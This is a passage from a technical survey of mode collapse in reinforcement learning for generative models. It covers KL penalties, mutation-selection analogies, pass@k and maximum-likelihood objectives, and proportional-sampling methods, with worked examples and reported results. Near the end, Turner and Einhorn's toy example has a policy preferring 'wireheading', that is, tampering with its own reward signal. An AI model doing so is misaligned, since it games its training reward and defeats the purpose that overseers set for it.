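The usual penalty, KL(p, q), is the reverse KL divergence, and KL(q, p) is the forward one. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode seeking", because minimising it settles on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL "mass covering". GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this description applies when a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, has to approximate a complicated one. A flexible policy can match the target under either divergence, so the result depends on the target that the whole objective defines.

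With a forward penalty, they show that the optimal shares are

p_i = β q_i / (Λ − r_i),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the shares add up to 1. Tied options again keep their reference ratio. In the example at β = 0.1, the shares are 0.204, 0.613, 0.134 and 0.049. D keeps almost 5%, compared with 0.009% under the reverse penalty, and mean reward is 0.924 instead of 0.966.

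When β is small, a worse option's share under the forward penalty is about β q_i/gap, so it falls in proportion to β. Under the reverse penalty, the share falls exponentially as 1/β grows. At β = 0.001, C's share is 0.0015 under the forward penalty and about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁷ under the reverse penalty.

The conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), states that with weak penalties and equal rewards, both directions of the KL penalty tend to favour a single high-reward region. This is a fair description of where most of the probability goes, since at β = 0.001 the forward penalty puts 99.8% on A and B. But a learner using the forward penalty would still draw C about once in 670 samples, often enough to notice if C's reward improved, whereas one using the reverse penalty would effectively never draw it.

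The two directions also differ when the reference gives an option zero probability. The reverse penalty is infinite for any policy that uses the option, so the option's share stays at zero. The forward penalty has no term for the option. If the example included a fifth option with a reward of 1.2 and a reference share of zero, the forward optimum at β = 0.1 would give it 78% of the probability. Language models normally give every possible answer some probability, so this difference is mostly theoretical for them.

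It is not always clear which direction of the penalty a training run uses. GRPO's designers intended the reverse penalty, but GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO may have estimated the forward one.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

With rewards of 0 or 1, the penalised optimum has a simple form. Let P be the probability that the reference model answers correctly and μ the same probability at the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives

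1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − P)/P).

To reach an accuracy of 90%, β must be 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, 0.45 if it is right half the time, and infinite if it is right 90% of the time. Because the same β gives different accuracies for different reference models, Dymetman suggests specifying the target accuracy instead. Higher accuracy requires a larger divergence from the reference, but the divergence at the optimum never exceeds ln(1/P), where P is the reference's accuracy.

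As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference with all wrong answers removed. This model has perfect accuracy, and its correct answers keep their relative proportions in the reference. Among fully correct policies, the penalty therefore favours the one that preserves the reference's variety of correct answers.

This limit is attractive, but a real model may be unable to represent it. Researchers call a family of models misspecified if it doesn't contain the target. A language model produces an answer one token at a time, so keeping every correct answer in the right proportion requires coordinated choices at every branch, whereas memorising one correct answer is much easier.

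To see what happens then, compare two policies that a model can represent. At weight β, the second scores higher if

its gain in accuracy > β × its extra KL divergence from the reference.

The right-hand side goes to zero with β, so when β is small enough, even a slightly more accurate policy scores higher. Dymetman gives an example with three correct and two wrong options. One policy is 93% accurate and stays close to the filtered model. The other is 98% accurate but puts 88% of its probability on one correct option. Their divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22, so the concentrated policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

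A small simulation shows the full effect. The possible answers are the 27 sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and an answer is correct if its first and last tokens match. The reference model's last token can depend on both earlier tokens, and about 35% of its answers are correct. The trained model's last token can depend only on the middle one, so the model can't reliably copy the first. Dymetman optimised the trained model with exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the effect.

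| 1/β | Entropy | Most likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest over about 18 others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. At 1/β = 5, the trained model mostly gives the three correct answers it can produce by repeating one token. As the penalty weakens further, it gives only one of them.

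Dymetman blames the reverse direction of KL and recommends objectives that target the filtered model directly, such as the forward divergence from the filtered model to the policy. The reverse divergence can't be used this way because it is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer. In the simulation, however, the restricted model closest to the filtered model by forward KL is right only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference. Variety and accuracy conflict in a model this limited, whatever the objective.

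Collapse can also occur without misspecification. Dymetman let the trained model consider both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model, but gradient ascent from the reference still led to collapse when β was small. Accuracy rose so steeply at first that the policy concentrated before it could approach the filtered model. Starting from a solution found with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman describes collapse in misspecified models as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and the simulation can't establish how strongly collapse affects large language models.

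### Mutation and selection in balance

In biology, the opposing force comes from errors in copying. Let r_j be the rate at which type j reproduces and M_ji the probability that an offspring of type j is of type i. The replicator–mutator equation is

dp_i/dt = Σ_j p_j r_j M_ji − V p_i.

The sum counts all new organisms of type i, whichever type their parents were. If copying is perfect, the equation reduces to the replicator equation.

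Consider two types and suppose that a fraction u of the better type's offspring are of the worse type, while mutations in the other direction are too rare to matter. The better type then grows at the rate r*(1 − u) − V, which must be zero at a resting point where it survives. Mean reward there is r*(1 − u). Since mean reward also equals r* minus the reward gap times the worse type's share,

worse type's share = r* u / gap.

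The numerator is the rate at which each organism of the better type produces mutants. With r* = 1 and u = 0.01, a worse type with a gap of 0.2 persists at 5%, and one with a gap of 1 persists at 1%. Mutation lowers mean reward by 0.01 in both cases, because the worse type's frequency is inversely proportional to the gap.

Mutation has a close connection to the forward KL penalty. Suppose that, at a rate μ, fresh draws from a fixed distribution q replace members of the population, whatever their type. Then

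dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − V) + μ (q_i − p_i).

This is also the natural-gradient equation for the forward penalty with β = μ, so the resting shares are the same. In the four-option example, with μ = 0.1 and new members drawn from the starting policy, D persists at 4.9% and mean reward settles at 0.924. The loss in mean reward can't exceed μ times the share of the worse options in q, which is 0.08 here. The fixed-share rule works similarly, with a uniform q.

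Mutation gives each rare option a steady inflow, so the inflow relative to the option's share p_i grows like 1/p_i. The force from an entropy bonus or reverse penalty grows only like log(1/p_i). Mutation therefore leaves worse options with shares proportional to the mutation rate, while a weak entropy bonus or reverse penalty leaves them with exponentially small shares.

### The error threshold

The worse type's share reaches 1 when r*u equals the gap. Beyond that point the better type disappears, because it produces accurate copies of itself more slowly than the worse type reproduces. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, now called the error threshold, in his 1971 theory of self-copying molecules.

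The threshold becomes severe for long sequences. Suppose the best molecule has L letters and reproduces w times as fast as every other sequence, and each letter has a probability e of being miscopied. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − e)^L, or roughly exp(−eL). The best sequence therefore survives only if

e < ln(w)/L, approximately.

For a sequence of 1,000 letters that reproduces ten times as fast as the rest, the limit is about 0.0023 errors per letter. In the table, the other sequences have a growth rate of 1.

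| Error rate per letter | Share of best sequence | Mean growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.56 | 6.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 3.68 |
| 0.002 | 0.04 | 1.35 |
| 0.0025 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling the length halves the error rate that the best sequence can tolerate. Raising its advantage from ten times to a hundred times only doubles that rate. In a finite set of sequences, rare mutations would still recreate the best one, so its share beyond the threshold would be tiny rather than zero.

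The calculation also assumes that a single wrong letter removes the whole advantage. If each wrong letter instead lowers the growth rate by the same small proportion, selection can act on each position separately, and the tolerable error rate per letter no longer falls with length.

An entropy bonus with coefficient ε has a similar limit when only one sequence earns a reward. With an alphabet of four letters and a reward gap of 1, the best sequence keeps at least half the probability only if ε is below about 1/(L ln 4). This limit also halves when the length L doubles. The transition is smooth in ε but very steep for long sequences. At L = 1,000, raising ε from 0.00070 to 0.00075 reduces the best sequence's share from almost 1 to almost zero.

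## Objectives that reward a spread of options

Bonuses, penalties and mutation keep a policy from reaching the maximum of its mean reward. Another approach replaces mean reward with an objective that is maximised by a mixture of options.

If the objective is strictly concave in the shares, meaning that moving more and more probability from one option to another brings diminishing gains, it has only one maximum, which can lie inside the simplex. At that maximum, all the options in use have the same marginal value, which is the rate at which the objective rises with an option's share. Under plain mean reward, the marginal value of option i is always r_i, so the best options keep the highest marginal value however much probability they hold.

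A simple objective of this kind is the mean reward minus c Σ p_i², where Σ p_i² is the chance that two independent draws give the same option. The marginal value of option i is then r_i − 2c p_i. In the four-option example with c = 0.5, the best shares are 0.4 each for A and B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D. At these shares, A, B and C each have a marginal value of 0.6, while D's is 0. With c = 0.1, the best policy uses only A and B, because C is worth using only when c exceeds 0.2. Strict concavity allows options outside the best set to keep some probability but doesn't guarantee that they will.

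Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar obtain a guarantee by adding an entropy term with a weight of at most 0.0001. The term works because the marginal value of entropy grows without limit as a share approaches zero. But the guarantee has little practical value at that weight, because adding the term to the objective with c = 0.5 would give D a share of about 10⁻²⁶⁰⁰.

### Growth that compounds

Suppose a plant produces two kinds of seed, one that survives only in wet seasons and one that survives only in dry seasons. Each season is wet with probability 0.6, and every surviving seed leaves four new ones. If a fraction x of the seeds are the wet kind, the population multiplies by 4x in a wet season and by 4(1 − x) in a dry one. The average multiplier is 1.6 + 0.8x, which reaches its maximum of 2.4 when all the seeds are the wet kind.

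But the multipliers of successive seasons compound, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm:

0.6 ln(4x) + 0.4 ln(4(1 − x)).

This function is strictly concave and has its maximum at x = 0.6, where the population roughly doubles each season. In 1956 John Kelly worked out the corresponding rule for gamblers who reinvest their winnings, and in 1966 Dan Cohen studied a similar problem for annual plants. Biologists call the strategy bet-hedging.

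The first dry season wipes out a population that has only wet-season seeds. Its chance of surviving ten seasons is 0.6%, yet the average size after ten seasons is about 6,300 times the starting size, because the few surviving populations are enormous. With a 60:40 mix of wet-season and dry-season seeds, a typical run of six wet and four dry seasons multiplies the population by about 1,250.

The advantage of mixing depends on how many new seeds each mismatched seed leaves. If it left two instead of none, the best mix would be 80:20. If it left three, all-wet seed would be best, even though the objective would still be strictly concave. Mixing also helps only if the seeds share the same weather. If each seed faced its own independent weather, a large population would grow at close to the average rate every season, and all-wet seed would again be best.

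Selection still concentrates the population in this example, but on a lineage that keeps a mix of options. If lineages with different fixed mixes live through the same seasons, the one with the 60:40 mix eventually outgrows all the others exponentially.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) aim to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps and assigns a flow to each step. Training adjusts the flows until the total flow into every unfinished object equals the flow out of it, and the flow into every finished object equals its reward. Suppose the first step in the four-option example chooses between two pairs, A and B or C and D. The flows to the pairs are 2 and 0.8, so the network picks the first pair with probability 0.71 and then chooses A or B with equal probability. If several paths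 lead to the same object, their flows add up to its reward, so an object doesn't gain probability by having more paths to it.

Sinha and colleagues aim for the same result with an ordinary policy gradient. Their method, inverse-probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. With r_i/p_i in place of r_i, the plain softmax gradient moves each logit at the rate

p_i (r_i/p_i − Σ_j p_j r_j/p_j) = r_i − p_i R,

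where R is the sum of all the rewards. The calculation treats the probability in the denominator as a fixed number. Without this step there would be nothing to optimise, because the average of r_i/p_i always equals R.

The logits stop changing when p_i = r_i/R. In the four-option example, R is 2.8, so the shares at that point are 0.36 for A and B, 0.29 for C and 0 for D, and the mean reward is 0.94. Options with equal rewards become equally likely. For A and B, this happens because log(p_B/p_A) falls at the rate 2.8(p_B − p_A).

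The same logit speeds result from plain gradient ascent on Σ r_i ln p_i. This is the objective from the seed example, with rewards in place of weather probabilities, and it explains why the resting point is stable. Write p* for the resting policy. Then

d/dt KL(p*, p) = −R Σ (p_i − p_i*)²,

so the divergence falls until the two policies are equal. Sinha and colleagues prove convergence with an equivalent function. The proof requires rewards that are never negative and not all zero.

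Unlike multiplicative weights, this method gives a different result if a constant is added to every reward. Adding 1 changes the rewards to 2, 2, 1.8 and 1 and the resting shares to 0.29, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.15. A larger constant brings the policy closer to uniform. The choice of zero point on the reward scale is therefore important. Doubling every reward does not change the resting shares, whereas under a KL penalty it would concentrate them. Rewards of 0 and 1 suit the method well, because the resting policy gives every correct outcome the same probability and every wrong one none.

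When outcomes are sampled in proportion to a graded reward, many mediocre ones can together outweigh a few good ones. If one outcome earns 1 and a thousand others earn 0.1 each, the best one gets about 1% of the probability and the mean reward is about 0.11.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change a target proportional to exp(r_i/α), where α is a positive constant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a term to GRPO that pulls the policy towards such a target within each group of sampled answers. Their method raised average solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% on a set of hard optimisation problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on versions with images. They state that a perfect match means sampling answers in proportion to exp(r_i/α), but their term compares average log-probabilities per token. It therefore treats two equally rewarded answers of 100 and 200 tokens,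 each with an average of −0.1 per token, as equally likely, although the shorter one is about 22,000 times as likely.

### Results with inverse-probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues tested inverse-probability scaling on the grid with symmetric high-reward regions, on HypoSpace and on molecule design. HypoSpace is a benchmark of reasoning problems for which a program can list every valid answer. They compared the method with GRPO on the grid and HypoSpace, and with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method in chemistry, on molecule design.

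| Test | Measure | Comparison method | Inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 2 dimensions | Distance from target (lower is better) | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Grid, 4 dimensions | Distance from target (lower is better) | 0.00052 | 0.00037 |
| HypoSpace, causal graphs | Valid answers found | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| HypoSpace, 3D structures | Valid answers found | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| HypoSpace, Boolean formulas | Valid answers found | 9.5% | 60.7% |
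| Molecules, any synthesis route | Number with reward above 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| Molecules, any synthesis route | Number with reward above 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 |
| Molecules, restricted reactions | Number with reward above 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 |
| Molecules, restricted reactions | Number with reward above 0.85 | 0 | 20 |

The gains on HypoSpace are large, but some others are modest. On the four-dimensional grid, the distance from the target fell by only 29%. Finding the first 100 molecules with any synthesis route and a reward above 0.80 took 554 evaluations instead of 605, a reduction of only 8%.

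In practice, the method has to estimate each outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group, and it sets a floor under the estimate so that rare outcomes don't get enormous rewards. On the causal graph problems, Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and floor, and recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. The table shows the best of the 15 results. Recovery varied irregularly across the combinations, although the researchers describe a clear trade-off between bias and variance. Raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered recovery from 35.3% to 25.6% with groups of 32, but raised it from 33.1% to 43.9% with groups of 16.

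The molecule results are harder to interpret. If all 64 molecules in a batch are different, each has the same estimated probability, so the method multiplies every reward by the same number and GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor. Scaling can therefore help only when molecules repeat. Some of the improvement may also come from replacing REINVENT's update with GRPO's, and the experiments included no plain GRPO run to separate that effect from the effect of scaling.

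*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to continuous outcomes, which almost never repeat exactly. It divides each outcome's reward by a local density, calculated by adding up how close the other outcomes in the group are to it. In a navigation task with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO ended with all its probability in one region. Density scaling gave each region between 23.6% and 25.8%, and a GFlowNet gave each between 18.7% and 31.8%.

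Density scaling didn't fully match the target within each region. Its mean reward was 4.59, against 3.44 for the GFlowNet and 6.96 for GRPO. If the reward equals the density of the four-peaked target, exact proportional sampling would average about 3.5. Density scaling's higher mean suggests that its policy still clusters too tightly around each peak. One would expect this when the density estimate blurs over short distances, because neighbouring outcomes then get almost the same scaling and probability still concentrates among them.

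### Penalising similar answers

None of these objectives recognises that two different answers may express the same idea. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose a penalty that does:

Q = Σ_ij k_ij p_i p_j,

where k_ij measures the similarity of answers i and j. Q is the average similarity of two independent draws. The earlier penalty Σ p_i² is the special case in which every answer resembles only itself.

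Suppose there are three correct answers. Two are different wordings of one method and have a similarity of 1, while the third uses a different method and has a similarity of 0 to both. An entropy bonus alone makes all three equally likely, so the first method gets two-thirds of the probability. If the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.1, adding the similarity penalty with a weight of 0.5 reduces the first method's share to 53%. With a small enough entropy bonus, the same penalty would also nearly equalise the earlier strategies with 2 and 100 wordings.

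Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar apply the penalty only to correct answers, so that it doesn't encourage a variety of errors. It still lowers accuracy, because it reduces the marginal value of correct answers but not of wrong ones. If a wrong answer with a reward of 0 is added to the three-answer example, its share is about 0.0015% under the entropy bonus alone and 0.24% with the penalty. They advise keeping the penalty's marginal effect on a correct answer below the reward for being correct.

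The method depends on a good measure of similarity. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar suggest comparing numerical representations of whole answers or, in mathematics, the structure of the proofs. A measure that responds mainly to wording would reward paraphrases. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the batch size, because every pair of answers must be compared.

### Raising the reward of rare correct answers

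GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual reference penalty but change the rewards so that its optimum treats all good answers equally. The optimum is proportional to q_i exp(r_i/β), with q_i the reference share, so two answers are equally likely when

r_i + β ln q_i = r_j + β ln q_j.

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation uses one good answer with a high reference probability as an anchor. It sets the reward of every other good answer so that its resting share equals the anchor's. In the four-option example with β = 0.1, B can serve as the anchor for A. A's reward rises from 1 to 1.11, and the resting shares of A, B and C change from 0.21, 0.62 and 0.17 to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The increase in A's reward is β ln 3, which exactly offsets B's threefold advantage in reference probability.

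The result depends on which answers count as good. If the threshold also admitted C, and C served as the anchor, A, B and C would each have a share of one-third, despite C's lower reward. Like the entropy bonus, this approach equalises the shares of individual answers rather than of methods. A bonus for a rare answer has no effect until the policy samples that answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that the change increased variety without reducing quality in language models and a chemical model. For right-or-wrong rewards, its ideal end point is a uniform distribution over the correct answers, the same as for inverse-probability scaling. But it calculates the correction from the reference model's probabilities instead of estimating frequencies from a small group.

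### Rewarding a set of answers

Some training methods reward a set of k answers if at least one is correct. If the model answers a question correctly with probability ρ, this objective, called pass@k, equals 1 − (1 − ρ)^k. It is concave in ρ, but on a single question a model that always gives the same correct answer still gets the maximum score.

Training on pass@k can preserve several strategies when different questions need different ones. Consider again the example in which strategy 1 always solves 80% of the questions and strategy 2 always solves the other 20%. If w is the share of strategy 1, the objective is

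0.8 [1 − (1 − w)^k] + 0.2 [1 − w^k].

| Objective | Best share of strategy 1 | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| pass@4 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| pass@64 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

For k ≥ 2, the objective is strictly concave in w and the best policy uses both strategies. As k grows, that policy approaches an even split and pass@1 falls. In this example, a developer who trains on pass@64 but lets users sample only one answer would lose 30 percentage points of accuracy.

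### Maximum likelihood instead of expected success

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average of ln ρ over questions instead of the average of ρ. The gradient on each question becomes

∇ ln ρ = (1/ρ) ∇ρ,

so a question with a 1% success rate gets 50 times as much weight as one with a 50% success rate. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the expansion that connects this objective to pass@k:

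ln ρ = −Σ_k (1 − ρ)^k / k, and hence ∇ ln ρ = Σ_k (1/k) ∇ pass@k.

Maximum likelihood thus combines training on pass@k for every k, with less weight on larger k. In the two-strategy example, the objective is 0.8 ln w + 0.2 ln(1 − w), which is maximised at w = 0.8. This is the same problem as the seed example, with kinds of question in place of kinds of season.

The extra weight almost removes the initial plateau of the plain softmax gradient. With two options and a reward gap of 1, raising the better option's share from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 4 units of time with the weight and 506 without it. Going from 0.5 to 0.99 still takes 51 units, compared with 54 without it, because the weight, 1/ρ, is close to 1 once the model usually succeeds.

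The factor 1/ρ does not help preserve variety among correct answers to the same question. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the gradient of ln ρ is the average gradient over successful answers only. With separate logits, the dynamics are therefore the same as in the version of STaR that samples until it finds a correct answer. The more likely of two correct answers pulls further ahead, and 1/ρ makes it do so faster than under expected success.

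The MaxRL algorithm samples N answers, sums the gradients of the successful ones, and divides by the number of successes instead of by N. If none succeeds, it makes no update. On average, this gives the first N terms of the expansion, so taking more samples changes the objective itself. The next table shows how much weight various objectives give to ∇ρ.

| Success rate | Expected success | GRPO | pass@16 | MaxRL, 16 samples | Maximum likelihood |
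|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.0005 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO also gives extra weight to hard questions, but it does the same for very easy ones. A longer version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this may contribute to the loss of pass@k under GRPO.

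That version reports results for a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.3% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 31.1% | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| PKPO, which trains on pass@16 | 30.7% | 53.6% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 33.2% | 60.3% | 83.4% |

MaxRL beat PKPO even at pass@16, the quantity PKPO was optimising. This may be because training on pass@16 almost ignores a question once the model solves it half the time (see the table of weights), whereas MaxRL keeps improving the model on that question, and the skills it learns may help with others. But Tajwar and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and tried only one value of k in this experiment. In their larger experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, MaxRL matched or beat PKPO trained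 with k = 4, 8 and 16.

In tests of two Qwen3 models on four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL improved pass@k over the untrained model in seven of the eight cases, while GRPO's pass@k declined at large k. During training on GSM8K, GRPO pushed success rates on individual questions towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL left them widely spread. These results fit the idea that MaxRL spreads effort across questions. They don't show that the model keeps more ways of solving any one question, because pass@k measures only whether at least one of k answers is correct.

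### Limiting total reinforcement

Ordinary policy gradients reinforce an option whenever its reward exceeds the mean, so its logit can grow without limit. In the online post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn propose limiting the total reinforcement an option can receive. Their method keeps a running prediction of each option's reward and reinforces the option by the difference between its actual and predicted reward, so reinforcement stops once the prediction is correct.

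Suppose each draw of option i adds η(r_i − m_i) to its logit and α(r_i − m_i) to the prediction m_i. The two change in a fixed ratio, so if the prediction starts at zero, the logit's total gain is (η/α) m_i, which approaches (η/α) r_i as the prediction improves. The policy then settles at the exponential tilt with τ = η/α, as long as it keeps drawing every option.

A reference penalty with β = α/η has the same optimum, so tied options keep their starting ratio and the method can't restore a rare correct answer. Turner and Einhorn's examples use τ = 1. At that value, the inferior option C is still the most likely in the four-option example.

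A limit on logits also doesn't prevent near-certainty when rewards are large. Turner and Einhorn consider a policy that initially chooses pizza with probability 1% and "wireheading", or tampering with its own reward signal, with probability 99%. The rewards are 10 and 100 respectively. They say the probability of pizza settles at 0.02%, but their rule of adding rewards to the starting logits gives about 10⁻⁴¹. The result depends on the scale of the rewards, as with a KL penalty.

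They blame the usual collapse on a baseline that oscillates as the learner tries different options. A commenter on the post replied that the learning rate causes the oscillation and that the oscillation doesn't cause the collapse. The exact equations support the second point, because the policy still concentrates even though mean reward rises smoothly.

Einhorn tested the method on a very small transformer that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous move. The rewards made alternating between cooperation and defection the best strategy. PPO learned to alternate almost immediately. The new method also alternated at first, but over 10,000 rounds of training it tended to drift back towards choosing at random, and the results varied between trials. Turner and Einhorn lean towards the view that it was converging to a uniform policy, not to the tilt the theory predicts, which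 would mean it avoided collapse by losing much of what it had learned.
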